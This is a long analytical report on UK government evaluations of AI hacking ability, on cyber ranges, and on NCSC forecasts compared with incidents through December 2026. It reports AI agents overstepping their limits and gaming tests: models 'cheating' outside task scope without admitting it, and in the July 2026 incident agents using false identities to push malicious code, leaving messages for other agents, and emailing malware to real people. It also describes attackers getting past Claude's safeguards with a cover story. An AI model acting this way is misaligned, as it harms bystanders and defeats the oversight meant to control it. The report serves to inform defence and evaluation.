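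The gap between the two estimates widens quickly. If a model has a horizon of 16 minutes, its successors two years later would have horizons of a little over two hours on the slower trend and about nine hours on the faster one. A defender who planned for the slower trend would be badly unprepared if the faster one held.

AISI's two estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The slower one, in the Trends Report, used models from early 2023 onward, and AISI called its eight months an upper bound on the doubling time. The faster one used only models since late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason through a problem before answering. Progress probably did accelerate around then, because others have found something similar. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested ten professional security experts, put the doubling time at 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7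 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The research non-profit METR's results for general software tasks imply 4.2 months. But Lyptus and AISI both use METR's method, so any flaw in it could affect all three estimates.

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI said it could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It also could not say how far above the trend the two models were, because it had no tasks long enough to bring their success rate down to 80%. Its longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time.

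The trend before these two models does not depend much on any single result. Leaving out one model at a time moves the doubling time only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The human times are a weaker point, since AISI had timed few people on the six longest tasks. The length of a task is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. Mythos Preview had failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks a month before AISI reported its perfect record on the longest ones. (AISI had received a newer version of the model in between, which may explain part of the difference.)

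### The Last Ones

AISI uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The best known, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this.

Long attacks are hard partly because each step is another chance to fail. If every step were equally difficult and one failure ended the attempt, a model that succeeded at 90% of steps would complete all 32 only about 3% of the time (0.9^32). To finish in 3 of 10 attempts, it would need to succeed at about 96% of steps. In practice, a model can retry a step or look for a way around it, and some steps are much harder than others. But this simplified calculation shows why small improvements in reliability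 can produce a sudden jump in completed attacks.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps. In December 2025, AISI had reported that models rarely got past the first of nine stages in one of its ranges.

GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish The Last Ones, in 2 of 10 attempts according to The Decoder. AISI's May post gives the figure as 3 of 10 without explaining the change. The same post reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on operational technology that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the Cooling Tower network, so its failure was weak evidence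 of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

Both ranges were easier to attack because they had no security staff and few defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

### Two scores for Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert tasks in AISI's April report. According to The Decoder, the GPT-5.5 results released a few weeks later listed Mythos Preview at 68.6% and GPT-5.5 at 71.4%. AISI does not appear to have explained why Mythos Preview's score changed.

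The newer version of Mythos Preview probably does not explain the difference, since it performed better than the old one. AISI more likely changed the set of tasks or ran new attempts. The suite did grow from 95 tasks at the time of the GPT-5.5 report to 96 by July. If there were, say, 20 expert tasks with five attempts at each, the difference would be four or five attempts out of 100, which could result from the model failing a single task it used to solve.

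Scores from the same report are safer to compare than scores from different ones, but GPT-5.5's lead of 2.8 points is too small to show that it was better at hacking. The easier tasks also do little to separate the two models, because both passed nearly all of them. GPT-5.5 scored 99% on the practitioner level.

### Zero Energy

AISI had deliberately left a weak route through its earlier ranges to guarantee that a solution existed and to let researchers count steps along it. This meant that a model only had to find a route that AISI had planted. AISI planted no route in Zero Energy, a range that took five months to design, build and secure. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range was meant to test whether a model could find a way through a network that experts had reviewed for weaknesses.

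The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate groups of Windows accounts and computers, for corporate work, management and research. The protections included software that watches each machine for malicious activity, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a special workstation for administrators. The model started on a computer with hacking tools and a connection to the network, but no login details. It had to recover the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password in the research network. An attacker can often use this scrambled form to take control without learning the password.

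AISI gave the models only this goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 completed runs, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never solved it.

Run times and costs also fell quickly. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) led with the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median is a better guide to what a user could expect, though an attacker who made several attempts at once would benefit from the fastest.

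Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) corrects a misleading claim in some coverage that the model had done in five hours what took people five months. People spent the five months building the network, which does not show how long a human team would need to break into it. AISI could not say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

The models' methods may matter more than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the protected services and designed experiments to test them. They also combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. An attacker who can only apply known techniques will struggle against a network with no known weakness, but these models could look for a new one. The NCSC had expected that kind of work to depend on skilled people.

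### The conditions of the test

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released that version with tighter limits on risky security work and reserves a more permissive one for approved security professionals. Safeguards reduce the risk of misuse but do not remove it, since AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested.

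The network had automated software that could block some actions, but no security team or AI system to investigate alarms or disconnect an infected machine. The test therefore provides no evidence on whether the models could stay hidden. The median run took 15 hours, which would give a real team plenty of time to notice something. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, gives some reason to doubt that the models could avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on tasks that test evading detection, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85%. If that pattern holds in real networks, the newer model is better at breaking in but no better at avoiding notice, and a company with good monitoring has more protection than Zero Energy had.

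The models also had an advantage that AISI had not intended. They were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing computers before reaching the protected systems inside. A mistake in the router's settings let them skip that stage by disguising their connections as coming from inside the network, though they still had no passwords. AISI therefore treats the result as an attack by someone who already has a foothold in the network. This is realistic, since a single employee who falls for a fraudulent email can provide a foothold, but it is easier than attacking from outside. In the next version, AISI will test the two kinds of attack separately.

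AISI had to turn off some Windows security features because they did not work well in a simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, makes it harder to steal login secrets from a computer's memory, so turning it off may have affected a test whose goal was to steal an administrator's secret. The machines also lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

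Other differences from a real company are harder to judge. Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now depend on. It also had no staff for an attacker to deceive, and none of the forgotten old servers that make many real networks vulnerable. A typical company might therefore be easier to break into, although its network would be larger and more confusing to navigate.

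AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and some conditions made the test harder for the models. They had no internet access, so they could not look up a technique or download a tool. AISI had tightened its rules on internet access after the August 2026 incident, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). No human expert guided the models, and better scaffolds or larger budgets might have improved the results. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time.

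AISI said the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. A model reaches that level if it can either develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems in the real world, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability.

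Whether it is enough depends on what counts as a "hardened target". Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, and thought it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened one. The two evaluators may have set different standards. Zero Energy was much better protected than AISI's earlier ranges, but it is hard to call it fully hardened, because no one was monitoring it, some protections were turned off, and there was an unintended way past the outer defences. It seems that the models can devise new attacks without help, but that their chances against a well-run company with an alert security team are still unknown.

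### What ten or twelve attempts can show

AISI's ranges are slow and expensive to run, so each result comes from a small number of attempts. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts may have a true success rate above or below 30%. The table gives a 95% confidence interval for each model's true success rate, calculated with the standard method for a small number of trials.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Compatible success rates |
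|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first reported result | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

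The limits are the success rates beyond which the observed result would be very unlikely. If the April version of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 7%, it would have less than a 3% chance of finishing three or more times in ten attempts. With a rate of 65%, it would have about the same chance of finishing three times or fewer. Similarly, a model that solves Zero Energy 74% of the time has a chance of 0.74^12, or just under 3%, of solving it twelve times in a row.

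The small differences between models on The Last Ones are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another. Even the improvement from 3 to 6 successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more in either direction would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower is better evidence that it improved. The gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy is much too large to be chance.

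For an attacker, a low success rate may be enough. A model with a 30% chance of success per attempt has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A real target might notice the first failure and shut the attacker out, but the attacker can instead try ten companies once each.

More runs would narrow these intervals, but the bigger problem is that Zero Energy is only one network. Twelve successes show that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably break into that network from that starting point, but not that it could break into 74%, or any other share, of company networks. To estimate that share, AISI would need many different networks, and each one on this scale takes months to build.

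### How far behind open-weight models are

The strongest models in these tests are closed, meaning people can use them only through services the developer controls. The developer can watch for attacks and ban users. Once an open-weight model is public, nobody can recall it, and anyone with the right skills can remove its safeguards. The delay before open-weight models catch up therefore gives defenders time to prepare.

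In July 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones by finding the older closed model that performed most like each new open-weight model. The best open-weight model for hacking at the time was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026. It matched the four-month-older Claude Opus 4.6 on the capture-the-flag tasks, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from most of 2025.

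The headline figure slightly understates how far behind the other model in the study, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was. It was five months behind on single tasks, but on the range The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of hacking ability. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. A model may also stall on a range because it cannot keep a long plan going rather than because it lacks a hacking skill.

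Open-weight models were cheaper to run. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs would help if the model's failures were random, but not if it got stuck at the same step every time. The models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the researchers asked again.

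If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with similar abilities would have appeared between August and November 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November, it would be between March and June 2027. These dates are only illustrative, because the comparison included no models from after February 2026. AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight developers can repeat the large jumps that came afterwards.

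AISI next assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, jointly with its renamed American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was published on 23 July, about a week before the planned release of the model's parameters. The evaluation included ExploitBench, a set of tests in which the model receives a vulnerability and must develop a complete exploit for it. AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American closed models.

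This is mildly reassuring, but the leading models had just improved greatly, and a model well behind them can still be useful to criminals. ExploitBench also starts from a known flaw, so a good score would not show that a model can discover flaws or work its way through a network. But the test closely matches one of the NCSC's main worries, which is how quickly attackers can turn a newly disclosed flaw into an attack.

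### Cheating

A model can also pass a hacking test without using the skill being tested. For example, a model asked to break into a web server might find the hidden text it needs in a file that the testers left behind by mistake. Finding the text this way does not show whether the model can attack web servers. AISI classes actions outside the scope of a task as cheating, and reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for this behaviour had attempted it.

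The researchers had not asked any of the models to cheat. The Decoder gives rates for five models, from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs). GPT-5.6 Sol cheated slightly more often than the older GPT-5.5, at 12.6% compared with 11.4%. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, so better models will not necessarily cheat less or more.

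Cheating is hard to detect from what the models write. They often did not mention it in their reasoning while working. When researchers asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI concluded that evaluators probably need to monitor what a model does, because they cannot rely on its own account. The word "cheating" does not imply intent to deceive, and the limits of the task may have been unclear to the model.

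Undetected cheating makes a model seem more skilled than it is. Cheating at rates of 8% to 14% could not explain the rise in success on expert tasks from almost zero to about 70%, but it could easily distort a comparison between two models whose scores are a few points apart.

Cheating is especially hard to distinguish from success in hacking tests, because real attackers look for mistakes that let them skip the hard part. For example, AISI had not meant the models to use the faulty router in Zero Energy. The fault makes the test a poorer measure of their ability to break in from outside, but a company with the same fault would have been just as exposed. A model that ignores the limits of its task is also a danger to whoever is running it, as AISI learned in August 2026 from a test in which the agents had access to the internet.

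## The forecasts to 2027 compared with events so far

AISI's tests show what AI models can do in a simulated network. The NCSC's forecasts of May 2025 were mostly about real attackers and their victims, so test results cannot show whether they were right. A model may be able to break into a company before any criminal uses it that way, and criminals may use it without doing more damage than before. There was little public evidence about use or damage until the autumn of 2026, when it began to accumulate quickly.

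The table compares the main judgements with events up to early December 2026. None of their deadlines had passed by then, so a judgement that had not yet come true still could.

| Judgement of May 2025 | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions become more frequent and intense | Almost certain | Probably right since September 2026, unclear before |
| AI improves existing methods more than it creates new ones | Highly likely | Right so far |
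| Attackers get better at exploiting known flaws | Almost certain | Right |
| Skilled attackers get better at finding zero-days | Highly likely | Ability shown, use by attackers open |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable, if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Open |
| AI hacking tools spread to more attackers | Highly likely | Right |
| A digital divide opens between systems | Almost certain | Probably right |
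| Attackers exploit organisations' own AI systems | Almost certain | Open |
| Attackers develop fully automated, advanced attacks | Unlikely | Not contradicted, but the estimate looks low |
| A technical surprise | Likely | Right |

The NCSC's public warnings in autumn 2026 were mainly about attackers using AI, so they provide little evidence for or against the judgement about attacks on AI systems.

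### Incidents recorded in the UK

The NCSC's annual figures do not show the increase it thought almost certain. In the year to 31 August 2026, reports of attacks rose by 6%, from 1,727 to 1,831, but cases in which the centre gave support fell by 21%, from 429 to 337, and incidents it rated as nationally significant fell by 61%, from 204 to 80. The 2026 figures come from Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) and those for the year before from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025).

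That last drop is hard to reconcile with the figure of four nationally significant incidents a week that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave in April 2026. At that rate, the NCSC would have reached 80 in twenty weeks, by the middle of January. Horne may have been using the previous year's average of 3.9 a week, or the NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents. Either way, the drop is poor evidence that the country became safer, just as the jump from 89 to 204 the year before was poor evidence that AI was making attacks worse.

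The reporting year also ended just before the NCSC noticed a rise in AI-assisted attacks. In late September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 3 November, officials were still saying much the same about exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). These statements are compatible if attackers were using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, or if reports of the attacks took a few weeks to come in.

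On 30 November Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, told a parliamentary committee that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) gives no numbers for this comparison, which would be true even if there had been only twelve attacks in those six months and thirteen in November. Victims are also more likely to look for signs of AI once the NCSC has described them. The rise is probably real, since the NCSC was hearing of incidents from several sectors, but its size is unknown.

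The NCSC cites government research estimating that malicious cyber activity costs UK organisations £14.7 billion a year. Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from an attack in 2025. Neither figure shows how much of the cost was due to AI, so the judgement about "intensity" remains untested.

### Known flaws and zero-days

The judgement on known flaws has the best support. The attacks behind the November warning used what the NCSC calls "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI agent run a series of hacking tools. Security companies had built these frameworks to test their customers' defences. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agents quickly tried one internet-facing service after another. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold for later use. The NCSC stressed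 that none of the weaknesses were new, which also supports its forecast that AI would mostly improve existing methods.

Software makers are also finding far more flaws than before. Martin says officials treat this as evidence that AI is transforming cyber security. In early November, however, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

The absence of a rise is only partly reassuring. If attackers exploit a fixed share of flaws and the number of flaws doubles, defenders have twice as many dangerous flaws to fix, hidden among twice as many harmless ones, even if criminals carry out the same number of break-ins. Attackers had also had little time to use the flaws that became known in the autumn.

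The NCSC also forecast that AI would shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the NCSC told organisations to fix internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". This advice is consistent with the forecast, but it reflects what the NCSC expects of attackers and is not a measurement of their speed.

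AI's ability to find zero-days is well ahead of any known use of it by attackers. Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of them, some decades old, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The company gave software makers access to the model through Project Glasswing so that they could fix the flaws. By November large suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Horne cited these numbers, which Martin reported, as proof that AI finds flaws faster than ever.

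Defenders made all of those discoveries. The NCSC's forecast was about skilled attackers, and a state that had used AI to find a zero-day would want to keep it secret, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence against the forecast. At least one intelligence agency has probably done with its own models what Anthropic did with a commercial one.

### The spread of tools and the digital divide

In May 2025 the NCSC expected skilled criminals to adapt commercial penetration-testing tools and get around the safeguards of AI models. Eighteen months later, it named six frameworks that attackers were using: Artex, Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. Artex, which was getting the most attention, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October 2026, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

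The attackers run these frameworks on cheap open-weight models or on closed models that they access through illegal resellers. Because this access is resold, a developer that bans one account may achieve little. The NCSC had foreseen the rental of finished tools more clearly than the resale of model access, but both let more people attack at lower cost.

There is also evidence for the digital divide. In a post of 1 December 2026, the NCSC wrote that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks. It did not say how large a proportion, and "perhaps likely" is not a term on the probability yardstick. It singled out organisations that do not meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of minimum protections, or the stricter framework for essential services. The government's own networks are on both sides of the divide, because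 they had weaknesses but also had AI searching for them. A trial called Project DROMOS, in which officials used frontier AI to search government systems, found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical. Most small firms do not have AI looking for flaws in their systems.

It is still unclear whether critical systems have become more vulnerable. The NCSC forecast that they would if defences lagged, and defences do seem to be lagging for now. Dave Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that ideas for autonomous AI defence were too immature to rely on. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and linked about 75% to hostile states. This shows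 that the problem is large, but proving that vulnerability has increased would require an equivalent figure for 2025.

### An espionage campaign and the forecast on automation

The NCSC forecast that attackers were unlikely (a chance of about 25% to 35%) to develop fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027. Six months later, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the first serious challenge to that forecast.

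Anthropic said that in September 2025 it had detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It believed the Chinese state was sponsoring the group. The operators chose the targets and built a system that gave Claude small tasks that each looked harmless alone. They told the model that it worked for a security firm and was testing a client's defences. Claude then studied the targets' networks, wrote exploit code, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value.

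Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six decision points in each campaign. The attackers got into only a few of the organisations they targeted. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces others would need to verify its account.

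If Anthropic's account is right, the campaign closely fits the NCSC's forecast that skilled people would stay involved while automating parts of an attack. By the same account, a group whose members made only a handful of decisions in each campaign still attacked about thirty organisations, so the forecast that full automation was "unlikely" offered little comfort.

The attacks of autumn 2026 may have involved even less human work. Agents used some of the footholds for further activity, and the frameworks can learn from a failed attempt and try again without a person. But the attacks relied on known weaknesses and ordinary security software, and they were noisy enough to detect easily. It would be an exaggeration to call them advanced. That summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also reached real systems during security tests, in most cases by basic means such as reusing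 exposed passwords. These were testing failures and involved no attacker.

AISI's Zero Energy results come closest to contradicting the forecast, because the two OpenAI models planned and carried out a sophisticated attack without human help. But the attack took place in a simulation, where the models had a foothold inside the network and there were no security staff to stop them. The NCSC warned that the results do not prove AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

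Part of the difficulty is that the NCSC's phrase "the development of" such attacks is ambiguous. It could mean that somebody has built the ability, in which case Zero Energy nearly settles the matter, or that attackers have the ability and use it, which no public case settles. The second reading is more natural because the NCSC went on to say that skilled attackers would "need to remain in the loop".

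About a year remains before the latest date the deadline could mean, and the estimate of one chance in three now looks too low. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach a level comparable to the Astra models during 2027, when anyone with enough computing power could run these open-weight models without safeguards. The original forecast was still reasonable, because it gave the outcome a substantial chance when, in May 2025, AI models had only just completed their first expert-level task in AISI's tests.

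The NCSC had predicted that a technical surprise was likely. Constantin quotes Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, who wrote of Zero Energy that "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

### How much one event can prove

A fully automated, advanced attack on a British company in March 2027 would count against the NCSC to a degree that depends on the rival forecast. If the NCSC had put the chance of such an attack at 30% and another analyst had put it at 60%, someone who had trusted them equally should then favour the analyst by two to one, which is a fairly weak preference.

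The NCSC's reputation as a forecaster depends more on its "almost certain" judgements than on the one about automation, because a failure would be much more damaging. If the NCSC gives an event a 95% chance, a rival gives it 70%, and it does not happen, the odds shift by a factor of six in the rival's favour (30% divided by 5%). If it does happen, they shift by a factor of only 1.36 in the NCSC's favour (95% divided by 70%). Several successes would earn less credit than multiplying these factors suggests, because most of the judgements depend on AI continuing to improve, so if one comes true, the others probably will too.

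### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits to millions of people, detected an intrusion on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026. By the next morning it had taken some online services down as a precaution, according to its statement that day (DWP, 2026). On Saturday it confirmed that the attack was deliberate and described it as an attempt to get unauthorised access to its systems. According to Pylas (2026), the prime minister's office had found no evidence of an attack on other departments.

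In a single answer to the committee on Monday, Burnham first said that the attack's speed and nature "does indicate" the use of AI tools, and later that "we are confirming" it (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Downing Street kept to the first, weaker claim. Pat McFadden, who had launched the NCSC's 2025 assessment and was now work and pensions secretary, told the Commons that his department believed AI tools had enabled the attack.

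The government has not said which agency reached this conclusion, named a suspect or explained what the AI did. The attack's speed suggests AI involvement, but for decades hackers have used ordinary scripts to work faster than any person could. Canada made a similar statement about its own networks on the same day, and KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026) notes that neither government has shown its evidence. The government may have good reasons for secrecy during an investigation. For now, outsiders cannot tell whether an agent ran the attack or a human hacker had some help from a chatbot, and only the first would be relevant to the forecast about automation.

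The known damage is moderate. Pensions and benefits were paid as normal. According to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack*, the online platform for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, came back on 2 December, while the services for pensions and for personal independence payment, a disability benefit, were still down. Some of the affected systems hold personal data, but the department had found no evidence that any was stolen. Much of the disruption came from the decision to disconnect services, which may well have prevented worse damage.

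Burnham ordered an investigation into the cause and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. If the investigators publish their findings, this could become the best-documented British case of an AI-assisted attack. So far, it is stronger evidence that a large department was vulnerable than that AI was decisive.

### How the NCSC's warnings hardened

On 30 March 2026, the NCSC and AISI published a joint post saying that AI could help defenders by scanning systems for weaknesses, sorting through alarms, and blocking suspicious traffic automatically. Eight days later, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and official statements soon changed in tone.

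In June the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They wrote that AI was "rapidly transforming cyber risk", expected the transformation within months rather than years, and urged leaders to act swiftly. By November Horne was warning of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. The NCSC's post of 1 December, published on the same day as the Zero Energy results, had "major step change" in its title, whereas in January 2024 the centre's previous chief executive had called AI's effect evolutionary.

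The formal probabilities changed less than the tone. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of a speech Horne gave to the defence think tank in June, reports that the NCSC judged it "likely" that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. A year earlier, the NCSC had been almost certain that AI would increase attacks through known flaws by 2027. The newer claim is bolder because it specifies "at scale", so the move from almost certain to likely on the yardstick does not show that the NCSC had become less worried.

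*Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the formal successor to the 2025 assessment, extends the NCSC's projections to 2028. In its annual review, published on 3 November, the NCSC judges it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, adds that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

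The practical advice stayed fairly constant while the deadlines shortened. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* summarises the NCSC's guidance as five steps: put fewer systems online, install fixes faster, deal with old technology, control who has access, and rehearse for an attack. In December the NCSC added that organisations should assume an old internet-facing system may already be compromised if they cannot scan, fix or monitor it. It also said any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, so a company that had relied on the NCSC's own May 2025 assessment would have to redo its analysis.

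### Do basic defences still work?

Sceptics about AI's role can cite the NCSC, which said in November that good basic security could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen in the new attacks. The NCSC's *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026) calls the fundamentals the best way to repel many common attacks. Horne blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", and has said that AI did not invent new ways to attack. On this view, a company that installs its updates and protects its passwords has little more to fear from an AI agent than from an amateur hacker.

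The annual review partly supports this. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with one of four old methods: an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, the misuse of a valid account or the exploitation of a remote service. Basic defences would not have stopped all of these incidents, because an attacker can use a zero-day against a public-facing application, and a convincing phishing email can fool a well-trained employee.

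The NCSC can also count only attacks that somebody noticed. Current frameworks are noisy, so they are probably over-represented in its evidence, and a stealthy intruder with a new exploit may not appear at all. The NCSC warned that future frameworks might be designed for stealth. The sceptics' case is much stronger for the attacks seen so far than for 2027.

Officials do not entirely agree on who benefits in the longer run. Chismon argued that attackers can use AI more freely. An attacker loses very little if an agent accidentally crashes a server, but a hospital that lets an agent disconnect its machines could harm patients. In the annual review, the NCSC said the structural advantage "will remain with defenders", who own their networks and can change them. Both can be right if defenders need a few years to learn to use AI safely, but the forecasts cover those same years.

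Installing fixes is the most basic defence, but even that is hard to do within a few hours when software makers are issuing fixes at record rates. A small firm whose only IT specialist is on holiday cannot meet that deadline, and neither can much of the government. When ministers published a plan for the government's own cyber security in January 2026, they admitted that they could not meet a target of protecting every government organisation from known vulnerabilities by 2030.

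## The July 2026 incident in the institute's cyber tests

On 4 August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without being told to. This happened between 25 and 28 July, during a routine comparison of two cyber ranges. The agents' task was to attack a simulated network, but they also had access to the open internet, and some of them searched it for a way to complete the task.

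### What AISI disclosed

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. An agent went beyond its task in ten of those runs, and AISI counted 19 separate actions of this kind.

| Model | Runs | Runs that went beyond the task | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five, but the rate is hard to generalise because the runs were not independent. One agent left messages and accounts online for other agents working on the same task, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier one had. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol had probably come across the messages and accounts too.

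In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It used false identities to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and the supply-chain attack failed.

AISI has not said how many people the agents targeted. Risky Bulletin reported that two people received malicious software by email. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said some actions had a limited effect. It gave human caution much of the credit. One member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

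On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun up to three days earlier. AISI had no system for monitoring the test as it ran.

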